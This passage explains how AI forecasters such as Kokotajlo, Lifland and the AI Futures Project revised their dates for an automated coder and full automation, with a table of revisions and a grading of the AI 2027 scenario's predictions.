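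In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. He had added time for mistakes he couldn't identify, and now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

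Their dates then moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. The forecasters attributed much of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. A few months later, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Another update in 2026 made their dates slightly earlier.

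| Revision | Event forecast | Change | What it was mainly based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2050 to 2040 | Further thought and discussion |
| Crox, 2025, first change | Full automation of the economy | 2040 to late 2034 | Measured growth in compute and algorithms |
| Crox, 2025, second change | Full automation of the economy | 2040 to 2032 | Judgement of what AI could already do |
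| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later | Less speed-up expected from AI-assisted research |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Probably AI's performance, not hardware |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | Probably AI's performance, not hardware |

Only the first of Crox's changes came directly from data on inputs, and the bigger surprise in that data was about algorithms. New hardware figures can't explain the AI Futures forecasters' revisions during 2026, because they hadn't updated the compute data in their model since December 2025. They based their later update on how much AI speeds up programmers, the leading AI company's revenue and METR's time horizons.

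Kokotajlo found it striking that these three measures gave him nearly the same date. The measures are less independent than they look, because the model converts each into a level of effective compute and then uses the same growth forecast to find the year. The forecasters tried not to look at the results before choosing values, but they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked ones that fitted their existing views.

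*AI 2027* provides a separate check because it made dated predictions about AI's progress. By the forecasters' own grading, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Kokotajlo calculates that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of that speed, or in early 2028 at 60%. The scenario did worse on politics than on technology. It predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, which the forecasters say doesn't seem to have happened.

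An earlier date in the new forecasts doesn't always mean that a forecaster expects the event sooner. The forecasters now predict what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. They didn't apply that condition consistently before 2026.
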